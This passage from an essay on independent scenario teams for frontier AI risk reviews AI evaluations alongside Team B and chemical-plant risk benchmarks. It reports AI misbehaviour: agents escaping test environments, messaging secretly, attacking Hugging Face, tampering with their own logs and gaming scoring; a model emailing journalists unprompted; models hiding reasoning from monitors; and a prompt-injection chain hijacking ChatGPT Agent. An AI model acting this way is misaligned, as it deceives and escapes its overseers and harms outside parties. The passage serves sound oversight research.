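| 15 | The developer's head of safety | Can overrule the manager |
| 20 | The scenario team | Can dissent, in words that nobody else may edit, but can't veto the release |
| 25 | The commissioner | Closes the row, or sends it back if the evidence doesn't support the decision |
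| 30 | The developer's chief executive | Can accept the risk in any row that is still open, by signing personally and telling the board |

Under these rules, a chief executive can accept a risk but can't reject a scenario. The NRC's commissioners had a similar authority to decide what private guards should have to face, but removing weapons from consideration didn't make those weapons harder to obtain. An accepted scenario's probability still counts in full toward the total, so if the total is above the developer's limit, the developer would have to add safeguards or publicly raise the limit.

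Missing a deadline should have an automatic consequence. If the developer doesn't answer in time, the row is marked "unanswered" and counts toward the total at the highest of the teams' estimates. If the scenario team doesn't comment in time, the record shows no dissent. The second rule prevents a team from stopping a launch by stalling.

Thirty working days is six weeks, a long time for a company that releases a model every few months, though much of the work can happen alongside testing. A set of 36 scenarios would require fewer than four decisions a day in the first ten days. Whatever the timetable, a commissioner can only refuse to close the row and tell the public why, unless a law or a contract gives someone the power to block a release.

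### A case for safety and a case for risk

Answering scenarios one at a time can hide a weakness that the answers share. The developer's answers about clinics, ambulances and hospital laboratories might each look sound on their own but all depend on the same account monitoring.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose that regulators review a developer's safety case alongside a "risk case" that other people prepare. As in a trial, one side would argue that the system is safe enough, the other would argue that it isn't, and the regulator would decide. Whoever writes a safety case tends to look for evidence that supports it, so somebody else should look for evidence against it. A scenario team could build its risk case from its few strongest scenarios, then attack the assumption they share.

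If the red team has to prove that a disaster will happen, every gap in the evidence favours the developer, which also holds most of the evidence. It would be fairer to ask whether the developer has answered the red team's risk case. But a team whose job is to argue for danger will always find some, and a regulator who knows less than either side might be persuaded by the better-written case. The earthquake studies dealt with this by separating the proponents of a model from the evaluators who judged it, and a regulator hearing two opposing cases would need its own evaluators.

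Some later work has favoured smaller challenges over a complete opposing case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a method in which reviewers look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a step in the argument might fail. It applies the method to an argument that a model can't give much help with cyber attacks, and suggests how developers could decide which defeaters to investigate first. Defeaters take less work to write than a full risk case and fit easily into a disposition record. But reviewers start from steps that the developer wrote, so they are less likely to find a harm that the safety case never mentions.

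### Outside review of developers' risk reports

Outside reviewers have questioned the whole argument of Anthropic's risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report as practice for duties that its safety policy might later impose. One of its internal teams and the outside group METR reviewed the report.

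METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. Anthropic had described nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model that poisons the training data of its successors. METR rated the claims about each route and agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. The review listed 23 problems in an earlier version, six of them significant, and 12 in the published version, three of them significant. Some of the 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original problems were no longer on the list.

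METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour. Such penalties could teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone reading its reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published.

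METR continued to disagree with one important Anthropic argument, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad motive might not be complex, because training could teach a model never to put the motive into words. METR thought this was unlikely in Opus 4 and that the model was too limited for such hiding to create a significant risk.

METR asked Anthropic to consider several changes for future reports:

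- put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, and share them with reviewers, since a statement that nobody found any is weak if few people looked;
- test monitors on known incidents, or on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave;
- develop harder tests for models that can complete tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours;
- predict a model's performance in advance, so that surprises are easier to notice;
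- explore removing discussions of scheming from the training data.

The review has no disposition record, meaning a list of what became of each request. METR says that Anthropic addressed many of its points and describes a few of the changes, but readers can't match the 23 earlier problems to Anthropic's answers. METR also worked mainly from the nine routes that Anthropic had chosen. It noticed a gap in two of them, because a model could hold back safety research by steering a team towards the wrong projects as well as by botching experiments. A disposition record would have made that a separate scenario that Anthropic had to answer.

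METR's 2026 reviews made changes easier to follow. For the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions and explained how the reviews differed. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version, and promised another review if any changes materially affected its opinion. For the second review, Anthropic gave METR five passages it had cut from the public report and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). METR (2026) also published an original and an updated review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Because both versions are public, readers can check whether Anthropic made the changes it had promised.

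Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, requires regular risk reports, but outside review of them only in certain circumstances. Other developers' nearest equivalents are looser. METR put a similar checklist to OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5, and OpenAI's embedded assessors examine selected claims. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers risks from the internal use of AI at several companies, none of which had the right to approve the report. METR considers that a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company can also ignore an industry-wide report more easily than a review of that company alone, unless the report ends with numbered findings and a date by which each company must reply.

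## Evidence from AI assessments

The clearest test of whether independent scenarios help would be to have two groups assess the same model with the same budget and deadline, and give the scenarios to only one of them. A reviewer who didn't know which group had the scenarios would then compare how many of the harms that later occurred each group had foreseen, which safeguards or release decisions had changed, and which probability estimates had become more accurate. None of the AI exercises described below worked this way. They show what outsiders can find, but not whether the developer would have found the same things on its own with a few more weeks.

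Those extra weeks matter because a second team adds working hours as well as independence. A fair trial would give an in-house team as many hours as the outside team. If the in-house team found as many new scenarios, the developer had lacked time rather than independence.

A trial on real releases would also need many releases. If ordinary assessments caught a serious problem 40% of the time and independent scenarios raised that to 60%, researchers would need about 97 assessments of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. That is far more major releases than the industry makes in a year. A simpler method is for the developer to file a dated record of its risk estimate and planned safeguards before it opens the outsiders' list of scenarios, and another afterwards. Comparing the two records shows what changed, but not whether an in-house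 team could have prompted the same changes.

### A problem planted on purpose

Researchers can plant a problem in a model and see who finds it, instead of waiting for real harms. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted the scoring system used in its training would reward, even when users would not want it. They asked four teams, who didn't know about this objective, to look for worrying behaviour and its causes. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only use the model as a customer would, and did not find it.

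This result fits the earlier argument for giving outsiders more access, but four teams are too few to establish it. If one team was bound to fail for an unrelated reason, such as inexperience, there was a one in four chance that it would be the fourth team. The teams also knew they were taking part in an audit, and the organisers had made sure there was something to find. They were investigating one existing model, so the game tested their ability to investigate rather than their ability to imagine a new chain of events.

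A commissioner could adapt the design for scenario writers. The organisers would invent a product, hide ten ways to cause harm in its technical documents, and give half the teams a developer's list that mentions only five. If teams with the list found fewer of the other five than teams without it, that would directly support starting with a blind round. Twenty teams could do this in a week without access to any company's secrets.

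### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each company turned off some of the filters that normally surround its models, and they exchanged results before publishing. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests, which compared four OpenAI models with two of Anthropic's own.

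Much of Anthropic's work relied on an AI agent that invented situations and played the user. The agent started from about 250 prompts, and the researchers averaged scores over roughly 1,250 long conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful tasks, such as planning attacks or making drugs, and a simple direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models in most of these tests.

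These were mostly better tests of known dangers. OpenAI (2025) said that Anthropic's findings generally matched its own research priorities, including misuse and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). But it also named three less conventional areas Anthropic had explored: whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior", and the spiritual language that some models start using in very long conversations.

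Whistleblowing comes closest to a new scenario. In one invented case, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and discovered that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times more water per person than the slums. When the board tried to restore the hotels' supply, the model emailed the evidence to journalists without being told to. Anthropic found such behaviour concerning because a model could misjudge the evidence or act on a false impression of wrongdoing. OpenAI described tests in these unusual areas as "additional confirmation" that its models generalise well. With a disposition record, OpenAI would have had to say whether it accepted the whistleblowing scenario, rejected it or planned to act on it.

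OpenAI's caution may have been fair in this case. The testing agent had told the model that it had full autonomy and put a file of press contacts where the model would find it. All the models Anthropic tested sometimes blew the whistle, but only when they saw what looked like very clear evidence of extreme harm and the setting made whistleblowing an obvious option.

Both companies also used some tests based on problems with their own models, and these tests could miss weaknesses that only the other company's models had. Anthropic had built one set of tests around the known problems of its Claude models, and OpenAI had taken some of its prompts from earlier attacks on OpenAI models. Anthropic acknowledged that no single research team could explore the full range of useful tests.

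Results also varied with the method. Anthropic ran a second testing agent 50 times on each model, with only a general instruction to look for worrying behaviour. In those runs, o3 was no longer better than the Claude models. A developer that saw only one set of results could misjudge which model needed work.

The exercise could not affect decisions to release these models, because all of them were already public. OpenAI later said that GPT-5 was better on sycophancy and misuse, and Anthropic later said that Claude Opus 4.1 had made significant progress on misuse. Neither company credited the exercise with these gains, and OpenAI said that it had already been working on sycophancy. OpenAI also said that the tests were not "full threat modeling" and did not estimate how likely the behaviour was in real use, so the tests are weak evidence about scenario writing.

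### Problems that developers fixed

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer on a user's behalf. The testers found two new security flaws and combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, which let them take control about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Security engineers already knew about both kinds of weakness, but the testers contributed the chain that joined them, which makes this closer to a new scenario than most findings by outside testers.

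METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, described earlier, led to corrections in the report. METR tested an assumption behind a known scenario by asking about training pressure. It also identified a variant that Anthropic had left out, in which a model steers safety research towards the wrong projects.

METR has also tested the software that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents for serious misbehaviour. In the test, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can read an AI agent's reasoning. METR therefore concluded that current models would find the same attack very hard. The exercise was a better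 test of a scenario that was already known.

In each case, outsiders started from a working product or an existing argument or safeguard. This makes their findings easier to confirm, because they can demonstrate the flaw or point to the weak sentence. A scenario about an event that has never happened is harder to confirm, so lists of successful findings will tend to make testing look more useful than scenario writing, even if both are equally useful.

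### The Hugging Face attack as a test of foresight

People had published warnings about AI agents before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so those warnings can be checked against what happened. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into outside systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart managed to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined the attack.

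METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in May, about seven weeks before the tests began. In it, METR warned about a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The table compares METR's summary of the assessment with what happened.

| What happened in July | What METR's summary said beforehand |
|---|---|
| Agents left their test environment and reached the internet | Listed breaking out of test environments and using exploits to reach the internet as examples of overreach |
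| They were trying to get a passing score on tasks, some of them impossible | Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish, or to appear to |
| They acted together without permission | Agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment |
| Agents in separate tests found each other and divided up the work | No specific warning |
| They attacked an outside company | No specific warning |

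METR therefore foresaw the motive and the first steps but did not single out the features that made the event so large. It also warned that sturdier rogue deployments would become much more plausible in the coming months. Others had described parts of the event too. Meta's published framework included a scenario in which a model breaks into a company's network without human help, and Murray and colleagues mentioned AI agents as a new kind of attacker but left them out of their risk models.

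After an incident, reviewers can easily give an old warning too much credit, because a broad phrase such as "rogue deployment" could have matched many different incidents. If the warning had been a full scenario record, with separate fields for the cause, steps, failed safeguards and harm, a reviewer could have scored each field. A useful record might have described agents in different tests contacting each other through a shared service, because an engineer could then have checked which services the tests had in common.

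OpenAI also had its own warnings. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the attack appeared in the company's research environment more than two months earlier, before METR's assessment came out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, and failed to act on others. The company didn't stop the tests even though it had evidence from its own systems, which is usually more persuasive than an outsider's scenario. This weakens the case that a longer list of scenarios would have prevented the attack.

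An independent scenario might still have helped staff interpret the escapes. An agent that escapes from one test can look like an isolated bug, especially to an engineer whose job is to keep the tests running. If a scenario on file had described how such escapes could lead to an attack on another company, the engineer would have had a reason to report the escape. But someone would have had to read the scenario, link it to the escapes and have the authority to stop the tests.

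Even one of the investigators had trouble picturing the event. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had wrong when she began the investigation. She expected a few agents that had escaped separately, or perhaps a single group, but found hundreds of agents working in teams. She didn't expect so much secret messaging. She was wrong about the agents' goal and about their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help each other. She also didn't expect them to tamper with the records of their own actions, which her team discovered on the second-to-last day of its investigation.

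Her mistake about the goal was common. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to a test in Hugging Face's data. METR found that the agents already had a general way to produce the answers. Most of them attacked to learn how the scoring software worked, because they believed it would check how they had got their answers. A developer that believed Fortune's account might just hide the answers better, but the agents would still have the same reason to attack the scoring system.

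METR made its correction after the attack, so it shows that outsiders can improve an explanation of an event, which is easier than predicting one. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope, so METR couldn't examine why the company had not acted on the earlier signs. METR has since called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's fixes would remove them. The Decoder reports that such investigations could take weeks or months.

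OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also warns that human attackers may start using groups of autonomous agents, and calls for security controls that do not depend on each other. Human attackers using groups of agents is a new scenario for other companies to consider, and it came from an incident rather than a scenario team.

### One reviewer and three false numbers

SaferAI's small check on its reviewer, mentioned earlier, tests whether an outside expert can correct probability estimates. The scenario was about ransomware attacks on small businesses, and the researchers had rewritten the reasons for the three false estimates, out of twelve, to match the new numbers. The expert objected to each of them:

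| Step in the attack | SaferAI's estimate | False estimate | Expert's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious software on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | A little high; suggested about 60% |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting data to use for extortion | 90% | 25% | This step would not be much of an obstacle |

The expert caught all three false estimates in the scenario, which Murray and colleagues took as a sign that their review process works, at least for cyber attacks. The result is encouraging but very weak evidence, because a reviewer who catches only 37% of false estimates would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The researchers had also warned the expert that the scenario might contain false numbers, a warning that most reviewers of a developer's risk report would not get.

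The published record doesn't show what the expert said about the other nine estimates. If he objected to most of them too, catching the three false ones would be much weaker evidence that he can spot false estimates. A reviewer who objects to 80% of estimates, whether true or false, would object to all three false ones about half the time.

The word "false" is also slightly misleading, because nobody knows the right answers. SaferAI described its evidence for all three original estimates as weak, and the expert suggested 60% for the first step, which differed from both versions. The experiment shows that his judgement was closer to SaferAI's than to the altered numbers, but he and SaferAI could still share the same mistake.

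Reviewing a number is also easier than noticing that something is missing. The expert could see every step he had to judge, like the mechanics who saw the full list of reasons why a car won't start. A better test of scenario review would remove a step or a whole scenario without leaving any sign of the gap, then see whether reviewers ask for it. It would need several reviewers, and some complete scenarios as controls to show how often reviewers ask for things that don't belong.

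### Why the published finds may mislead

The public mostly hears about the problems found by outsiders that a developer or an assessor chose to publish. Suppose outsiders report 200 problems in a year, of which 30 are real. If developers announce only the ten they fixed most quickly, the public sees ten successes but not the other 20 real problems or the 170 false alarms. Selective publication can also make outsiders look less useful than they are, because developers have reasons to keep a serious problem secret until they have fixed it, or permanently.

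Outsiders often have less time as well as less access. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR cites Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, as saying that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. When testers find nothing in such a short time, the result is weak evidence about the model and even weaker evidence about independent scenarios, because testers in a hurry will usually check the dangers they already know.

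Limited access can produce false alarms too. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models through software designed for Claude, GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all conversations. Anthropic blamed its software for these errors, but a reader who didn't know this might have concluded that the models were less capable, or less safe, than they are in normal use. OpenAI had a similar problem when it tested Claude's resistance to jailbreaks. In one test, Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI had allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

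Even a correct test result may not carry over to the real world. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them. This behaviour can't change a written scenario, but it can affect the test that a developer uses to dismiss the scenario. Developers should therefore hesitate to mark a scenario as "tested" if the model showed signs of knowing it was being tested.

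Supporters of outside review seldom consider the effects of false alarms. Each one takes up engineers' time, and a developer that has investigated ten unrealistic scenarios may pay less attention to the eleventh. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged this risk. They were unsure how many real problems their tests missed and how many of the problems they found were real, and they said their artificial situations might draw out behaviour that rarely matters in practice.

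A commissioner can start collecting the missing numbers without waiting for a full trial. For each team, it can use the disposition record to count the scenarios that were new to the developer, those that led to a test or a safeguard, and those that the developer rejected with evidence the commissioner accepted. The developer should also log the hours it spent on each scenario. If the commissioner published the totals for every team, including those that found nothing, the figures from ten assessments would show whether independent teams were mostly finding real gaps or mostly creating work.

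## Evidence from intelligence, industrial safety and forecasting

Nobody has collected such figures for AI yet, but intelligence agencies and chemical plants have used competing teams for decades. Historians can compare some of those teams' claims with later events, and engineers have had several teams assess the same plant to see how much they disagree.

### Team B and the Soviet threat

In 1976 a group of outsiders challenged the US government's assessment of Soviet nuclear forces, in an exercise now known as Team B. The intelligence agencies jointly wrote a National Intelligence Estimate of those forces every year, and it could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed that the estimates understated Soviet progress. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, held off the board's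 first request for a rival assessment in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to one.

Sixteen outside experts worked in three teams with access to the agencies' secret data. One team studied how accurate Soviet missiles were, and another studied how well Soviet defences could stop low-flying aircraft. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied what the Soviet Union wanted its weapons for. "Team B" usually means this third team.

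The advisory board, which already thought the estimates were too mild, helped choose the panel's members. Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms-control official, wrote that the panel's major conclusions "had been publicly and repeatedly aired", as quoted in Militarist Monitor's critical account, *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome.

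Pipes's panel concluded that the Soviet Union did not accept mutual assured destruction, the idea that nobody can win a nuclear war because both sides would be destroyed. It argued that Soviet leaders were building forces to fight and win such a war, and that American analysts had missed this because they assumed the Soviets thought as they did.

Many of the panel's specific claims were wrong. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was 235. It also described the Soviet economy as large and expanding. Cahn later reviewed the panel's claims about weapons and said they were all wrong. Raymond Garthoff of the Brookings Institution judged that virtually all its criticisms of the official estimates were wrong, and that its corrections always made the threat look bigger.

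The US Navy would not share its data on submarine detection with either the panel or the CIA. The panel insisted that the probability of advanced Soviet research in this area was greater than zero, a claim that was almost impossible to get wrong. The panel would have had to make a more specific claim if it had used a scenario record with a field for refuting evidence.

The panel still has defenders. Pipes said in 2003 that the evidence had completely confirmed that Soviet nuclear strategy differed from American strategy. *From the Archives* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2025), which reprints parts of the panel's report, argues that some of the faults the panel described still affect American assessments, including the habit of looking at each weapons programme in isolation. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a review in the CIA's archive, called the panel's central complaint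 "close to the mark", because the agencies did too little to understand Soviet thinking. But it found the charge that they had consistently underestimated Soviet intentions "far too simplistic".

Both sides can claim to be right partly because they defend different claims. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, points out that Soviet military doctrine clearly called for taking the offensive if war came, which hardly anyone disputed. But there were also many signs that Soviet leaders would do almost anything to avoid a nuclear war. The panel blurred the distinction between how the Soviets planned to fight a war and whether they were willing to start one. An AI scenario team could make the same mistake by showing that a model can escape from its test environment, then writing as if it had shown that the model would try.

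### Choosing a team for its conclusions

Team B was independent of the agencies it criticised, but the board that wanted a harsher estimate helped choose its members. A red team therefore has to be structurally independent of whoever commissions it, as well as of the developer. A regulator could get the assessment it wants without giving any instructions, by appointing people who have spent years predicting disaster if it wants to block a release, or people who dismiss such predictions if it wants to attract AI companies.

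Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who sat on the Senate committee, defended the selection. He argued that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to pick people who disagreed with them. He added that those who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased. This is a good argument for including dissenters, since a panel that agreed with the CIA would have had little to add. It does less to justify a panel made up only of dissenters, because readers could not tell whether the members had drawn their conclusions from the evidence or already held them.

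The committee wanted outside critiques to continue, with more varied panels and closer monitoring. Senator Gary Hart was harsher and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker.

A commissioner of AI scenarios can check for this kind of selection by having each team member write down, before the blind round, the five dangers they expect to put on the list, and then sealing the answers. If the finished list contains little else, the team has mostly repeated what it already believed. The scenarios may still be right, but the commissioner has reason to recruit the next team from somewhere else.

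The two technical teams did better. The committee found that they had a real exchange of views with the agencies' analysts and "clearly made a constructive contribution", while the argument over Soviet objectives was less conclusive. All three teams had the same sponsor, so the difference probably came from their questions as well as their members. Misuse scenarios resemble the question about missile accuracy, because testers can measure whether a model finds software flaws. Scenarios about a model's own goals are closer to the question about Soviet intentions. A model's goals may be easier to study than Soviet intentions were, though, because researchers can run the model a thousand times in the same situation.

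The agencies also handled the debate badly. They sent fairly junior specialists to argue with famous and articulate outsiders, which made it harder to tell whose evidence was better. A one-sided account then leaked to the press. A developer should send the people who know its safeguards best, and the commissioner should agree with both sides in advance on when and how to publish the results.

The committee had declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody could assess the quality of the two arguments without doing so. This is a serious objection, but nobody in 1978 could know how many bombers the Soviets would have in 1984. Whoever commissions an AI red team will face a worse version of this problem, because a developer may replace a model within months, long before anyone knows whether a rare disaster was likely. They will mostly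 have to judge how the team worked, even though a well-run team can still be wrong.

### Several teams, one chemical plant

When engineers disagree, they have an advantage over intelligence analysts because they can compare their calculations line by line. From 1988 to 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a benchmark exercise in which 11 teams analysed the risks of a chemical installation. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that the results showed "very large differences", but that the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. A second exercise, also called ASSURANCE, aimed to trace them between 1998 and 2001.

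Seven teams from research institutes, consultancies and a safety regulator assessed a real ammonia store. It had ten pressurised tanks, a refrigerated tank that held 15,000 tonnes, a pipeline, and unloading areas for ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents, visited the site once and could send questions to the staff. Each team then looked for hazards with its own methods.

Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that all seven teams found the most important hazardous events, although their scenarios differed a lot in detail. Six teams estimated how often each event would happen, and the seventh counted how many safeguards would have to fail. The six estimates differed by up to four orders of magnitude, so the organisers gave everyone the same pipe lengths, operating hours and numbers of deliveries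 and had them calculate again.

| Event | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first attempt | The same, with shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | about 6,800 | 44 |
| A ship's tank ruptures | about 250 | about 250 |
| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or comes loose | about 25,000 | 14,000 |

Most of the disagreement about the 10-inch pipe arose because the teams assessed different things. One team considered 10 metres of it and others 900 metres, and some counted the pipe as in use all year while others did not. Two AI scenario teams could differ in the same way if one assumes a model has a thousand business customers and the other assumes a million.

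For the truck arm, a single team caused almost all of the remaining gap. It split the event into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flange badly. Failure data existed only for the first cause. The team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without this team's figure, the highest estimate would be 40 times the lowest instead of 14,000 times.

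Lauridsen and colleagues call that team's estimate exceptionally pessimistic. It may be, but a truck that moves while still attached can break the arm, so the other teams might have been too optimistic. Nobody knows the true frequency at this plant, so the exercise could measure how much the teams disagreed but not which was closest.

### How much of the spread came from the scenarios

Lauridsen and colleagues used their own judgement to rate the importance of each source of uncertainty with stars. They gave two stars to differences in the first, qualitative stage, in which the teams identified hazards. They gave five to the definition of a scenario, more than to any other source. They did not calculate what share of the spread came from the choice of scenarios.

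Comparing only the names of scenarios can hide disagreement, as the refrigerated ammonia tank shows. Every team listed "catastrophic rupture", but some took it to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke and the concrete wall around it held, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof failed. With these different assumptions, the estimated distance at which half an hour's exposure would kill 1% of people ranged from 250 metres to nearly 5 kilometres.

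Even so, every team that did the calculation put the plant over the Dutch limit, which was 10 people affected for accidents with a yearly frequency of 1 in 100,000. The teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 people, based on a dense population that the organisers had invented around the plant. In their first estimates, these teams also agreed that the rupture of a truck's tank was the least likely of the shared events. A developer's limit could work in the same way, because the commissioner doesn't need to know which team's total is right if every total is above the limit.

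The ammonia teams' agreement on hazards probably carries over to AI less well than their disagreement on numbers. The dangers of ammonia are long established, and the teams could use standard checklists and records of past accidents. No such checklists exist for frontier models, so AI teams are more likely to miss each other's scenarios, as the usability teams did with the hotel website. The ammonia teams' estimates differed greatly even with decades of data on broken pipes, so teams that estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe should expect to differ even more.

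### Inspectors with someone else's list

A third exercise comes closer to what a regulator does with a developer's risk report. In *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007), ten reviewers from newer and prospective EU member states acted as inspectors and examined a list of accident scenarios that a plant's operator had written. Some of the reviewers worked for safety authorities. The plant processed maize and stored sulphur dioxide and ethanol.

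The operator had listed only one cause, a collision, for the worst scenario, in which a railway tank wagon releases 54 tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Six of the ten reviewers said other causes were missing. They named design errors, corrosion, overheating and a nearby fire. The review also identified a missing scenario, the overfilling of an ethanol tank.

All ten nevertheless said the authorities in their countries would find the hazard analysis acceptable, although two had reservations. Fabbri and colleagues note that a reviewer often has to do a separate hazard analysis to check a list for completeness, which they considered too much to ask of an authority.

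The exercise gives the blind round some support from practice. People who read an operator's list can find gaps in it, so review is useful, but inspectors may approve a list whose gaps they have just pointed out. An independent scenario team could do the separate analysis that the inspectors had no time for. No reviewers in the exercise worked without the list, so we can't tell whether they would have found more. The plant was also simple enough for one person to understand, unlike a frontier model and everything people connect it to.

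### Assigned and sincere dissent

Telling an insider to disagree is cheaper than using an outside team. Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, combined the results of earlier experiments on this in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990). A devil's advocate criticises a plan without offering another. In dialectical inquiry, someone also builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. Schwenk compared both with the usual practice of giving decision makers an expert's recommendation without criticism. He found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert's advice alone, but found no such clear advantage for dialectical inquiry.

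Assigned critics are less useful when a group needs new ideas. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters prompted more and better solutions, even when the devil's advocate was known to believe the position they had been told to argue. Other work by Nemeth suggests this may be because people who hear an assigned critic look for more support for what they already believed.

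A developer's employee who plays the pessimist for an afternoon may therefore catch a weak argument, but is less likely to make colleagues think of a new kind of harm. Scenario teams should include people who are really worried about something, because sincerity makes others think harder. But sincerity also makes a one-sided panel more persuasive, and Pipes's panel was full of sincere dissenters. A commissioner needs people with different sincere worries, and someone else to judge their claims.

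The experiments involved small groups, often of students, doing short tasks that researchers could score soon afterwards. No developer's profits depended on the results. The experiments are reasonable evidence about how people respond to disagreement in a meeting, but much weaker evidence about whether a company would delay a release because of such disagreement.

### Do analysts' techniques work?

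Since the intelligence failures before the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war, American intelligence agencies have widely taught their staff structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for questioning an assessment, such as listing its assumptions or writing alternative futures. Scenario teams use fault trees and grids for a similar purpose. The agencies rarely checked whether the techniques worked.

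In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), of the research organisation RAND, made a small start on evaluating these techniques by comparing intelligence papers that used them with papers that did not. The papers that used them generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes, which is the benefit scenario writing should bring. But the techniques were not assigned at random, so analysts who already thought broadly may have been more likely to use them. A broader range of outcomes is also not necessarily a more accurate one.

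The best-known technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, has had a stricter test. Analysts list every possible explanation in a table, mark which evidence conflicts with each, and try to eliminate explanations instead of confirming a favourite. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not on a problem with a known answer. Those taught the technique skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced their bias towards a favourite explanation was mixed, and there were signs that it made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

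*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that analysts who didn't use the technique were slightly more accurate than those who did. After the analysts had finished, the researchers adjusted each person's probabilities to add up to one and then averaged them across people, which reduced the average error by 61%.

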